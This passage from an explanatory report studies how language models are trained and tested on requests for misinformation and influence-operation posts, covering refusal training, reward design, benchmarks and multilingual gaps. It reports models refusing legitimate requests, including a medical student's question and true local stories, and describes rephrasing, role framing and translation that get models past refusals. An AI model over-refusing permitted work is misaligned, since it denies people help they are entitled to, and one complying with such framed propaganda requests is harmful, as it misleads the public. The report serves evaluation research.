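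In another experiment, Kim and Kim added the opening apology only to responses whose requests contained the word "shoot", about a fifth of the safety examples. The model then answered 72% of harmless prompts containing "shoot", down from 88%. Its answer rates for "drug" and "steal" did not change, and its rate for "kill" fell only from 82% to 80%. However, its rate for prompts about money also fell, from 60% to 42%, even though the apology was attached to a different word.

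The safety examples came from the Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset, where a typical refusal begins "I'm sorry, but as an AI language model". Bianchi and colleagues attributed over-refusal to too many safety examples, but the wording of the refusals may also have contributed. With fewer apologies in the refusals, the training data might have been able to include more safety examples without causing over-refusal.

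Safety fell slightly. Mistral-7B answered none of the malicious requests after training on statements with reasons, but it answered 6% after training on reasons alone and 8% when the reasons named the requested act. On tests with more elaborate attacks, keeping or dropping the apology made little difference.

These experiments covered general harms, but they give some support for using corrections when the problem is a false claim. A reason that names the specific problem with the water plant speech is more or less a correction. A correction would not work for a true post under a false identity, so the reason there has to be the deception itself, such as "Readers would think a nurse was vouching for this." Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of target reduces false refusals in a dataset about propaganda.

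### Teaching the rules along with the responses

Large developers have also tried training models to reason about a written policy before they answer. Melody Guan and colleagues introduced an influential version, deliberative alignment, in 2024, and OpenAI used it for its reasoning models o1 and o3. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how it works:

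1. Developers write a policy for each category of risk and assign each training prompt to a category.
2. They add the policy to the prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering.
3. They record the model's reasoning and answer, and a judge model with access to the policy removes unsafe answers.
4. They fine-tune the model on the original prompt, without the policy, and use the recorded reasoning and answer as the target.
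5. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for complying or refusing correctly.

In step 4, the model has to produce reasoning that refers to a policy it can no longer see, so it learns the policy's content. For misinformation, this reasoning could state that the policy allows one-sided speeches but forbids invented hospital cases. Such reasoning is much more informative than an apology, provided the policy correctly separates acceptable requests from harmful ones.

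The method still trained the model to either comply or refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show how this can fail. They asked o3 for the current, wiring and battery needed to ignite a firework material from a distance. It answered in full when they phrased the request as a dry technical problem, but refused when they asked for the same information more bluntly. A propagandist could presumably exploit the same weakness by asking for a "press release" instead of a "fake story".

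### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe-completion training to fix this, and the company used it for GPT-5. The fine-tuning stage is similar to that of deliberative alignment, but the model chooses whether to answer directly, give limited help within the policy, or refuse with a brief reason and an alternative.

The larger change is in reinforcement learning. One grader scores how safe the response is, *s*, from 0 for a serious violation of the policy to 1 for none. Another scores how helpful it is, *h*, also from 0 to 1. A response can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked or by offering something else that serves the user's goals. The reward is

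*r* = *h* × *s*.

Here is how this might work for the water plant speech, with invented scores.

| Response | *h* | *s* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false speech, as ordered | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| A speech that hints at a cover-up | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| An honest speech asking for test results | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |

If the developer added the scores instead of multiplying them, the false speech would receive a reward of 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would only slightly favor the refusal. Multiplying the scores gives a seriously unsafe answer no reward, however helpful it is, and gives a bare refusal very little.

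To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users on sensitive topics. The safe-completion version was safer on requests with unclear intent and about equally safe on the others. It improved most in how politely and usefully it declined, and its safe responses to malicious requests scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. On clearly benign requests the gain in helpfulness was small, so the experiment is only modest evidence that the method reduces over-refusal.

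Human reviewers broadly agreed in a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the new version's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new version more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time.

The prompts provide little evidence about misinformation. Illegal activity made up 67% of them, and a single category covering "harmful political influence attempts," leaks of personal data and defamation made up another 9.8%. Yuan and colleagues do not report results for political influence separately.

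The method may also work differently for misinformation. With explosives, most of the danger is in the details, so a general answer can be both useful and safe. Removing details from a false news story doesn't make it harmless, and a vague story about sick children may even be harder to refute than a precise one. A safe response has to change what the text claims, and the grader has to be able to identify which claims are false.

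Judging the output also doesn't help when nothing in the output is wrong. A covert influence operation may ask for fifty accurate posts in the voices of fifty invented residents, and each post could get the highest score for safety and helpfulness. Training based on judging outputs probably works better against false claims than against influence operations.

### One developer's published recipe

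xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a combination of these methods. The company, which makes the chatbot Grok, first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning about its refusal policy, in the spirit of deliberative alignment. It then used reinforcement learning on both benign and harmful requests to improve the boundary between them. For "certain domains", which it does not name, it added techniques similar to safe-completion training. The data came from real use as well as synthetic examples, and xAI used the model itself to turn requests into attacks.

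Including benign requests in the training data should discourage blanket refusal. But xAI describes its aim as refusing requests "with a clear intent to violate the law", and a lot of misinformation is legal. In many countries a resident could post the story about the forty children without committing a crime, so a model could follow this policy and still write the post.

xAI's model card for Grok mentions disinformation only in a section on manipulation, which tested Grok with a game where it tried to get another model to say a secret word. Grok won 8% of the games, but this is weak evidence about whether it would write a fake news story. Grok complied with almost none of the several thousand forbidden requests in xAI's own set. The card doesn't report how often Grok refused legitimate requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether training it to keep answering them worked.

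## Measuring misuse and legitimate use together

xAI is not the only company to report how its model handles forbidden requests without reporting how it handles legitimate ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of responses that did not break the company's policies in eight categories, such as extremism, hate and self-harm. The card has no matching results for legitimate requests, and none of the categories covers elections, misinformation or influence operations.

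Other tests measure both misuse and legitimate use, but they can give the same model very different scores. In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a discrimination score of almost 100 in its developer's election test and 56 in an independent test of propaganda requests. Both results can be right because the tests used different requests and defined failure differently.

### The discrimination score as a diagnostic test

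The discrimination score is *B* − *H*, where *B* is the compliance rate on benign requests and *H* is the rate on harmful ones.

Medical researchers have used the same quantity since 1950, when the statistician William Youden proposed an index for rating diagnostic tests. A good test detects the disease in people who have it (sensitivity) and clears people who don't (specificity). The index, now called Youden's *J*, is

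*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

A language model can act as a test for harmful requests, with a refused or weakened response as the positive result. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful requests it stops, 1 − *H*. Its specificity is the share of benign requests it fulfils, *B*. Therefore

*J* = (1 − *H*) + *B* − 1 = *B* − *H*.

Claude Haiku 4.5's rates on InfoOps Bench (70% and 9%) give a *J* of 0.91 + 0.70 − 1 = 0.61. Ministral 14B's rates (96% and 91%) give 0.09 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.05.

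A model that ignores the content of requests scores 0, whether it refuses all of them, none of them or a random tenth. Ministral 14B scored only 5. A negative score means the model helps with harmful requests more readily than with legitimate ones.

### One harmful request in a thousand

The score doesn't account for how common harmful requests are. The table applies the rates that Quelle and colleagues measured to a million requests for a political post, on the assumption that 1,000 of them, or 0.1%, are harmful. The true share probably varies a lot between products.

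| Model | Discrimination score | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused or weakened | Legitimate requests affected per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 63 | 660 | 39,960 | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | 63 | 750 | 119,880 | 160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61 | 910 | 299,700 | 329 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 35 | 370 | 19,980 | 54 |
| Ministral 14B | 5 | 90 | 39,960 | 444 |

If *q* is the share of requests that are harmful, the last column is

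((1 − *q*) / *q*) × ((1 − *B*) / (1 − *H*)).

The first three models have almost the same score, but Haiku affects about five times as many legitimate requests as GPT-5.4 Mini for each harmful one it stops. The last column is a poor guide on its own, because Gemini 3.6 Flash does best on it while letting through 63% of the harmful requests.

A more useful measure is how many more legitimate requests are affected for each additional harmful request stopped. Replacing Kimi K3 with Haiku would stop 160 more harmful requests and affect 179,820 more legitimate ones, or about 1,124 for each harmful request stopped. The discrimination score weights the two compliance rates equally, so when one request in 1,000 is harmful, stopping one harmful request offsets affecting 999 legitimate ones. Haiku's ratio is slightly higher than that, so its score is slightly lower than Kimi K3's.

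Few developers would deliberately choose that trade-off. A user can delete unrequested advice about journalism ethics from a post in a few seconds, while an outright refusal might delay a campaigner by an afternoon. A propagandist who gets a refusal may use another model. The result also depends heavily on *q*. If one request in ten were harmful, Haiku would affect only three legitimate requests for each harmful one it stopped.

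### How InfoOps Bench collects its claims

Quelle and colleagues automated the whole process of turning state propaganda into test prompts:

1. A monitoring system collects articles and posts from media outlets, officials and diplomats linked to Russia, China and Iran.
2. Software extracts self-contained allegations that would do harm if people believed and shared them, and merges repeats of earlier claims.
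3. A language model assumes that each claim is false and rates, from 1 to 10, how harmful it would be if a large share of citizens believed it. A claim that the government is about to impose martial law nationwide would get a 10.
4. GPT-5 mini fact-checks the claim by searching a list of mainstream news outlets and fact-checking sites.
5. Each week the benchmark samples 50 high-harm claims for testing, and the scores leave out any that the fact-check found to be true.

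Each claim goes into four prompts. The simplest asks for a social media post, which is how an operator might prompt a model when feeding it claims in bulk. The most elaborate gives the model a role, such as news influencer or advocacy campaigner, as an operator might do if they expected a refusal. The models often had to respond to recent claims without being able to search the web.

A judge model, Mistral Small 3.1, then decides whether the response contains text that someone could post, whether that text still makes the claim, and whether the model warned that the claim was false or doubtful. A general reminder to verify before sharing does not count as a warning. If the text does make the claim, the judge also grades what the model did to it. Here is how the grades might apply to the invented claim about the Marlow Bay water plant.

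| Grade | Example | Counts as compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified | "Forty children are in hospital because of the new water plant, and leaked emails prove the utility knew." | Yes |
| Preserved | "The new water plant has put forty children in hospital." | Yes |
| Attenuated | "Some parents in Marlow Bay have questions about the new water plant." | No |
| Claim absent | "The hospital has no record of any child falling ill because of the plant." | No |

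The test keeps claims labeled "unverifiable" in the fact-check, so a model can lose points for writing a post about one that turns out to be true.

### Seventeen models in July 2026

Quelle and colleagues define "integrity" as the share of responses that neither preserved nor amplified the claim. It ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table breaks down the results for seven of the 17 models as percentages of all responses.

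| Model | Amplified | Preserved | Attenuated | Claim absent | Wrote a post of some kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.1 | 7.9 | 2.7 | 88.3 | 19.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 20.0 | 66.8 | 55.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.7 | 24.5 | 13.7 | 61.0 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 44.5 | 35.4 | 20.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.5 | 62.3 | 11.7 | 24.5 | 82.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.8 | 50.7 | 15.6 | 17.9 | 85.0 |
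| Ministral 14B | 62.2 | 28.5 | 6.9 | 2.4 | 99.9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Ministral 14B both wrote a post nearly every time, so counting only refusals would have shown no difference between them. But Ministral usually made the claim worse, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did and weakened or omitted the claim in more than half of its posts. OpenAI's safe-completion training may be the reason.

Attenuated posts count as safe, though a propagandist might be satisfied with a post saying that parents "have questions". If these posts counted as misuse, GPT-5.6 Sol's compliance with harmful requests would rise from 44.5% to 79.9%, while Haiku's would rise only from 9.0% to 11.7%.

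Refusing a claim is also different from correcting it, and a correction would be more useful to someone who had believed the claim. Haiku had the highest integrity, but only 50% of its responses described the claim as false or questionable, compared with 81% of Opus 5's.

Model size did not explain the results. Mistral's three models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all complied with 88% to 91% of harmful requests. Elaborate prompts did not increase compliance either. Across the models, the direct request for a post got the most compliance, and a request to rewrite the claim got the least.

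Some comparisons are less reliable than they look because the claims change every week. The scores for Haiku and the Ministral models are based on about 6,000 responses each, collected over a longer period, while most of the newer models had about 1,100. Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of harmful requests and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, with about 3%, but part of that gap could come from a difficult set of claims. The July figures also predate the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

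### Two sets of legitimate claims

A high integrity score could mean that a model recognises propaganda or that it avoids politics. InfoOps Bench includes 50 uncontroversial facts to distinguish between the two, but the set is small.

Testing each of 50 claims with four prompts gives 200 responses per model. If a model's four responses to a claim are independent, the margin of error on Haiku's 70% is about 6 percentage points. If the four are always alike, the margin is about 13. Both margins are too large to rank models that score 61, 62 and 63.

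The facts are also very easy to tell apart from the propaganda. Most legitimate political writing is more heated than a post about which city hosted the Olympics, and the set has nothing like an angry op-ed or a true report of an alarming event. A model could therefore score well by treating anything dramatic as propaganda. Haiku's 70% may also understate how often users would have received a usable post, since it lost points for adding ethics advice even when the facts were intact.

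Quelle and colleagues used their 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, to check whether Chinese-developed models were avoiding harm or avoiding politically sensitive topics. These claims also make a harder benign set than the first one because they are true but accusatory. The last column of the table shows the discrimination score recalculated with them.

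| Model | Complied: harmful claims | Complied: uncontroversial facts | Complied: facts critical of China | Score with uncontroversial facts | Score with facts critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 13% | 70% | 83% | 56 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 70% | 55% | 61 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 34% | 96% | 78% | 63 | 44 |
| GLM 5.2 | 76% | 99% | 92% | 24 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 25% | 88% | 24% | 63 | −1 |
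| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67% | 96% | 18% | 29 | −49 |

(The scores in the fifth column come from unrounded rates, so some differ by a point from the subtraction.)

Changing the benign set reverses the ranking. Kimi K3 falls from joint first to slightly worse than random. DeepSeek V4 Flash promoted claims from state media far more readily than it wrote that the army had crushed the Tiananmen protests. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, behaved much like a Western model. Opus 5 wrote posts criticising China more readily than posts about the Olympics, which suggests that its caution on the first set had little to do with how sensitive the topic was.

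A filter run by Kimi K3's developer blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China before the model could answer, and returned an error message that identified the cause. This filter accounts for at most 28 points of the model's 64-point drop between the two benign sets. The rest probably came from the model's training, although another filter that left no trace could have contributed.

For most commercial models, outsiders cannot make even this rough division. Someone testing a mitigation dataset could still run the claims and prompts from InfoOps Bench on a downloadable model before and after training it on the dataset.

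All of the prompts were in English. Quelle and colleagues expect that compliance with harmful requests would be higher in many other languages.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge matched human labels 92.3% of the time on whether a response complied, and 84.6% of the time on the exact grade (amplified, preserved, attenuated or absent). Quelle and colleagues do not say how many responses people labelled.

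Such errors can matter a great deal when compliance is low. If the judge wrongly reported compliance in 7.7% of the responses that did not comply, a model that never helped a propagandist would appear to help 7.7% of the time, and most of Haiku's 9.0% could be the judge's mistakes. The error rate for clear refusals must be lower in practice, because Opus 4.8's measured compliance rate was about 3%, and false alarms cannot exceed that. The mistakes are probably concentrated in borderline posts, such as those that repeat a claim with a mild caveat.

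The effect on the discrimination score is easy to calculate if the judge is equally accurate on harmful and benign requests. Let *a* be the share of non-compliant responses that it marks as compliant, and *b* the share of compliant ones that it marks as non-compliant. Then

measured score = true score × (1 − *a* − *b*).

The term in brackets is the judge's own Youden's *J*. If both kinds of error were 7.7%, the measured scores would be about 15% too low, and Haiku's true score would be 72 instead of 61. Such errors would lower every model's score by the same proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. The ranking could change if errors affected one company's writing style more than another's, or if the judge treated benign posts differently, as this one may have done with Haiku's ethics advice.

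People also worry that a judge will favour models from its own family. That did not obviously happen here, as a Mistral judge ranked the Mistral models last. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes another benchmark that used Claude Opus 4.5 as its judge. Experts from the anti-propaganda organisation Propastop had validated the judge. Claude models took the top places and Mistral's were in the bottom third. Because judges from both companies produced a similar order, favouritism is unlikely to explain the gap between Claude and Mistral models.

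### Anthropic's election tests

In April 2026, Anthropic reported one combined score per model for its 300 harmful and 300 legitimate election requests. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet 4.6 to all but one (99.8%). Both scored lower in the simulated influence operations, at 94% and 90% respectively.

A combined figure doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A model that refused everything would score 50%, and so would one that refused nothing. Anthropic has since reported the two kinds of request separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, also introduced a set of election conversations based on 12 scenarios, such as targeting voters by psychological profile, writing code to clone an official's voice and packaging invented election claims to go viral. A simulated user makes each request gradually more harmful. Anthropic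 runs each scenario ten times with different users and lengths, for a total of 120 conversations.

The same tests appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. The table shows both cards' results for models without Anthropic's standard chat instructions.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Legitimate requests refused | Conversations handled appropriately |
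|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (July) | 100% | 0.33% | 90% |
| Opus 5 (July) | 100% | 0.17% | 91% |
| Fable 5 (July) | 99.33% | 0% | 88% |
| Mythos 5 (July) | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Mythos 5.1 (September) | 99.67% | 0% | 90% |

The single requests no longer distinguish these models. The same Fable 5 model scored 99.33% on safety in July and 100% in September, so differences of one or two requests are not meaningful. Even if a model makes no mistakes in 300 attempts, its true failure rate on requests of that kind could still be as high as about 1%.

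The 120 conversations are more informative, but they cover only 12 scenarios. A model that always failed in one scenario and never in the other 11 would score 92%, and so would a model that failed occasionally and unpredictably across all 12. The first model would be much more useful to a propagandist, who could rely on the one scenario that always worked. Anthropic does not break the scores down by scenario, so they don't distinguish between the two models. Since all of the scenarios involve potential violations of Anthropic's rules, the test also doesn't measure whether a model grows too suspicious of a genuine campaigner during a long conversation.

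Other evaluations would score some of the responses that Anthropic praises differently. When someone asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel in which a character makes a deceptive phone call about polling places, the model helped with the scene but left out the words of the call, because they would work equally well outside the novel. That seems a reasonable compromise, but a novelist who needed the dialogue got a weakened response. In another case, the model repeatedly refused to create a list of invented supporters but described in prose how someone could put one together, which a simple count of refusals would miss.

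### Why the same model scores 100 and 56

Claude Opus 5 responded safely to all the harmful requests in Anthropic's election test and refused 0.17% of the legitimate ones, which gave it a discrimination score of 99.8. It scored 56 on InfoOps Bench. Both tests used the model without Anthropic's chat instructions, so the settings were similar.

Much of the gap comes from how legitimate requests were scored. Anthropic counted refusals, while Quelle and colleagues also counted posts the judge considered weaker than the user wanted. A model that added a warning to every campaign leaflet could pass the first test but do badly on the second.

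The harmful requests also differ. Those in Anthropic's set violate its usage policy, and the election setting often makes the problem obvious, as when someone asks for false information about voting. In InfoOps Bench, the only suspicious part of a prompt may be a false claim, and the claim may be too recent for the model to know it is false. A model could miss some of these prompts and still recognise every obvious case.

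Prompts of the same general kind can also be much harder. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the company's ordinary single-request tests, which cover many kinds of harm, as nearly saturated. Anthropic therefore generated 140,000 new prompts, disguising the intent of the harmful ones and adding long justifications or academic framing to the benign ones. The table shows how often four models refused benign prompts.

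| Model | Ordinary benign prompts refused | Harder benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 6.01% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 8.50% |
| Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.04% |

Sonnet 4.5 refused least on the ordinary prompts and most on the harder ones. It treated a detailed explanation as a sign that the user was making up a story, and refused to tell a medical student about common symptoms of chemical exposure. Journalists and researchers who explain their work carefully could be refused for the same reason. Disguising the harmful prompts made much less difference, and all four models still responded safely more than 98% of the time. These prompts still contained their harmful purpose despite the milder wording, whereas a mildly worded request to promote a false claim often does not.

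OpenAI also makes its tests hard. Those in the card for GPT-5.5 Instant use conversations that earlier models handled badly, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. If one model scores 83% on such a test and another scores 100% on an easier one, readers can tell very little about which is safer. Results are comparable only if they come from the same requests and are graded in the same way.

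### Persuasion from cake to terrorism

Sorting requests into harmful and benign leaves out the many that fall in between. The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, which the research organisation FAR.AI released in August 2025, covers more of the range. It prompts a model to persuade someone of a statement and measures how often the model tries. The statements run from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, through political controversies and conspiracy theories to support for terrorism.

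The test addresses a gap in ordinary safety tests. Leading models almost always refused to help a user commit a serious crime, but many would try to persuade someone else to commit one. In August 2025, even the most cautious model attempted this persuasion in about a quarter of the clearly harmful cases.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on models from late 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 now tried to persuade in fewer than 10% of the clearly harmful cases. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried in almost all of them, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

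The prompt in these tests described the task as a research study and instructed the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without those two sentences, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade 75% of the time. The amount of reasoning had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% on the low reasoning setting and 25% on the high one, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both. Kowal and colleagues found that the rate also rose and fell sharply between successive releases of Gemini Pro. A published score may therefore apply only to one release of a model on one setting.

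The conspiracy theories are the part of the test most relevant to misinformation, and the newer models improved only slightly on them. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for conspiracy theories only 15% to 20% of the time, up from about zero for the earlier models, even though they almost never promoted terrorism. If the test had included only cake and terrorism, both would probably have had excellent discrimination scores.

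## Whether the protection holds for new claims, languages and later training

A mitigation dataset contains a few hundred or a few thousand requests, but users will send millions that are not in it. The training is worth doing only if its effect carries over to those requests. Researchers call this generalisation. New requests can differ from the training examples in at least six ways. In the table, the training example is the invented post saying that Marlow Bay's water plant has put forty children in hospital.

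| What changes | A request that the dataset does not contain |
|---|---|
| Claim | A post falsely saying that the town's bridge is about to collapse |
| Topic | A post falsely saying that the council has cancelled an election |
| Language | The water plant post in Igbo |
| Country | The same claim about a water plant in Nepal |
| Audience | The same post, rewritten to alarm retired churchgoers |
| Wording | A scene in a story where a nurse reads the post aloud |

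Each row needs its own benign counterparts too, such as an honest post about the plant in Igbo.

Splitting a dataset at random into training and test examples does not test most of this. If the same request appears in eight languages, some versions will probably land in both sets, and the model can pass by remembering the claim. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) avoided this in a 44-language safety dataset by keeping every version of a request in the same set.

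### New claims

A claim missing from the mitigation dataset may still appear in the model's pretraining data. That data includes many refutations of the idea that vaccines cause autism, so training a model to apply such information in its responses could cover that hoax without any examples of it. For a rumour that started yesterday, the pretraining data contains no refutations for the model to draw on.

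In a 2023 experiment by Vykopal and colleagues, models argued more against notorious health hoaxes, such as chemtrails, than against regional stories, such as one that Nigerians could print their own voting cards for the 2023 election. The researchers suggest this is because the models had seen much less text about the regional stories. Adding a paragraph of background to the request also made the models' articles agree more with the false narrative, and someone promoting a new claim would have good reason to add one. These models are long out of date, but newer models also haven't seen text about events after their training.

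A change of topic also matters, since the models that Raza and colleagues trained on health claims rejected fewer false claims about politics than about health. Nobody seems to have published the obvious test for a misinformation dataset, which is to train a model on last year's hoaxes and test it on this month's. A source such as InfoOps Bench, which collects fresh claims every week, could supply the test claims.

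Rules about the form of a request might carry over to new claims better than knowledge of particular claims. For example, a model does not need information about a water plant to detect that a user wants invented testimony from a nurse.

### Countries and languages

Khan and colleagues released GlobalLies in April 2026 to test how protection varies around the world. Native speakers collected false claims from fact-checkers in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and Arab countries. They turned these into 440 requests for articles and translated each into Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Igbo, Nepali, Turkish and Urdu. To cover 195 countries, they turned the requests into templates with blanks to fill from a list of 6,867 countries, cities, politicians and other names.

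Native speakers first read the responses to the original requests. For claims about the United States, Llama 3.3 wrote the article 68% of the time in English and more than 97% in Nepali. For claims about Nigeria, it did so 69% of the time in English, 88% in Urdu and 100% in Nepali. GPT-4o wrote 77% of the articles about Cameroon in English, 93% in French and all of them in Urdu. However, GPT-4o complied less in Igbo than in other languages. Khan and colleagues think it may refuse more when it is weak in a language, which would make this protection accidental.

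They then ran the filled-in templates through Llama 3.3 alone, producing 669,280 responses. It complied with about 66% of English requests about the United States and the United Kingdom, 82% about Yemen and 83% about Eswatini. Compliance tended to be lower for countries with a higher Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy.

The correlation in English was modest, at −0.35, so the index accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in compliance between countries. Compliance was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the index. In Nepali, Farsi and Urdu, the correlation was not statistically significant.

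Part of the gap between countries may come from names, because a model is more likely to recognise an American celebrity than one from Eswatini and might be more careful about people it recognises. In English, the compliance rate was 41% for templates about public figures and 58% for those about politicians, but 77% for those about countries and 88% for those about religious groups. In Nepali, it was between 76% and 89% for every type of template.

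English was also not always the safest language in this larger run. Llama's rates for individual countries ranged from 63% to 83% in English and from 56% to 75% in French. Llama graded its own responses here, and its grades matched human labels about 90% of the time, so small differences between languages could come from grading errors.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 date from 2024 and are no longer current. Neuwinger and colleagues tested newer downloadable models, along with Llama 3.3, on 200 general harmful requests in up to 60 languages. The table shows some of their results.

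| Model | Harmful requests answered, English | Harmful requests answered, translated | Benign requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |

Olmo refused every harmful request in English but answered about one in seven of the translated ones. Qwen's results show that this gap is avoidable. GPT-OSS was as safe as Qwen but refused nearly a third of the benign requests. That figure is probably too high, because fluent speakers who checked a sample of these requests agreed that only 65% were benign.

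Llama 3.3 did worse in English than in translation here, but English was its safest language in the human-graded part of GlobalLies. Developers therefore can't assume that a multilingual test of requests about weapons or malware will predict how a model handles requests for false news stories.

### Training in more than one language

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested whether training in English protects every language, which would save developers a lot of work. They used direct preference optimisation in 12 European languages to train versions of Llama 3.1 to prefer refusals over harmful answers. Other people had already removed the refusals from these versions. The table shows how often the trained models still gave harmful answers. The lower-resource languages, for which less training text exists, are Polish,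 Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Model and training data | Six higher-resource languages | Six lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, English only | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama 70B, all 12 languages | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Llama 8B, English only | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Llama 8B, all 12 languages | 1.1% | 6.0% |

Training the larger model on English alone left serious gaps, including a rate of 19.8% in Slovenian. For the smaller model, English alone worked slightly better in the lower-resource languages, which is hard to explain. The 12-language dataset was also 12 times as large, so some of the larger model's improvement may have come from having more data rather than more languages. The researchers scored responses to everyday requests for fluency but did not measure over-refusal.

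Models often refuse to translate harmful requests, which makes it hard to create multilingual training data. Neuwinger and colleagues got around this by replacing the harmful phrases with labelled blanks, translating the harmless sentence that remained, and then filling in the blanks in the new language. Filling the blanks with harmless terms instead produces a harmless version of the same request. They report that training on this data made models safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests across languages.

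This would work less well for misinformation, because a filled-in claim can turn out to be true, as the Marburg virus story did for Ghana. Khan and colleagues checked 50 of their filled-in requests and found two that could be true. That 4% error rate is tolerable in a test, but in training, such errors would teach the model to refuse accurate stories.

Some evidence suggests that models detect harmful requests even in languages where they fail to refuse them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covers 23 languages and finds that a model's internal activity separates harmful from harmless requests well in most of them, with an AUC above 0.85. Strengthening the internal signal associated with harm in higher-resource languages restored many of the missing refusals.

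If the same is true of misinformation, a fairly small number of examples in each language might be enough to teach a model to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful. But a model can recognise a request for help with a weapon from its meaning, whereas it can't tell a false story about a Nepali minister from a true one if it knows nothing about the minister.

### Filters and web searches

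Adding a filter does not solve the language problem. Khan and colleagues ran the GlobalLies requests through three generations of Meta's Llama Guard filter. The first two flagged about 10% or less in every language. Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6% in English, 50.3% in Urdu and only 9.1% in Igbo. The researchers attribute most of the increase to a new defamation category, which would help mainly with lies about named people. They don't report flagging rates for true claims, so the high figure for Urdu could mean that the filter detects more falsehoods in Urdu or that it flags more Urdu text whether or not the claims are true.

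They also had Llama 3.3 search the web before writing. The model read five pages, decided whether they supported the claim, and wrote the article only if they did. This reduced misinformation by up to 53%.

However, the search stopped the model from writing many articles based on true claims, nearly all of which it had written without searching. The model seems to have treated a lack of confirmation as evidence that a claim was false. It would therefore refuse a local reporter with a true story that no one else has published. Khan and colleagues suggest giving verified journalists separate access. The search often worked best in the language of the country concerned, but it worked poorly in Igbo, which has less material on the web.

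### Tailoring a claim to an audience

Propagandists can also ask a model to tailor a falsehood to particular readers. In *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation*, Leite, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how such tailoring affects refusals. They gave eight models 324 false narratives and 150 reader profiles, each combining a country, a generation and a political leaning. The resulting dataset, AI-TRAITS, contains about 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. The table excludes garbled responses and shows how often each model wrote the article without refusing or adding a warning.

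| Model | No particular audience | Tailored to a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 98.0% | 98.8% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.6% | 93.8% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| All eight | 78.2% | 82.2% |

Tailoring requests to a profile increased compliance in seven of the eight models, though often only slightly. The effect was largest in English, at nearly 8 points, and almost zero in Hindi. The tailored requests were also longer and contained extra instructions about style, so the profile may not have caused the whole increase. A control with equally long instructions and no profile would have shown how much of it the profile caused.

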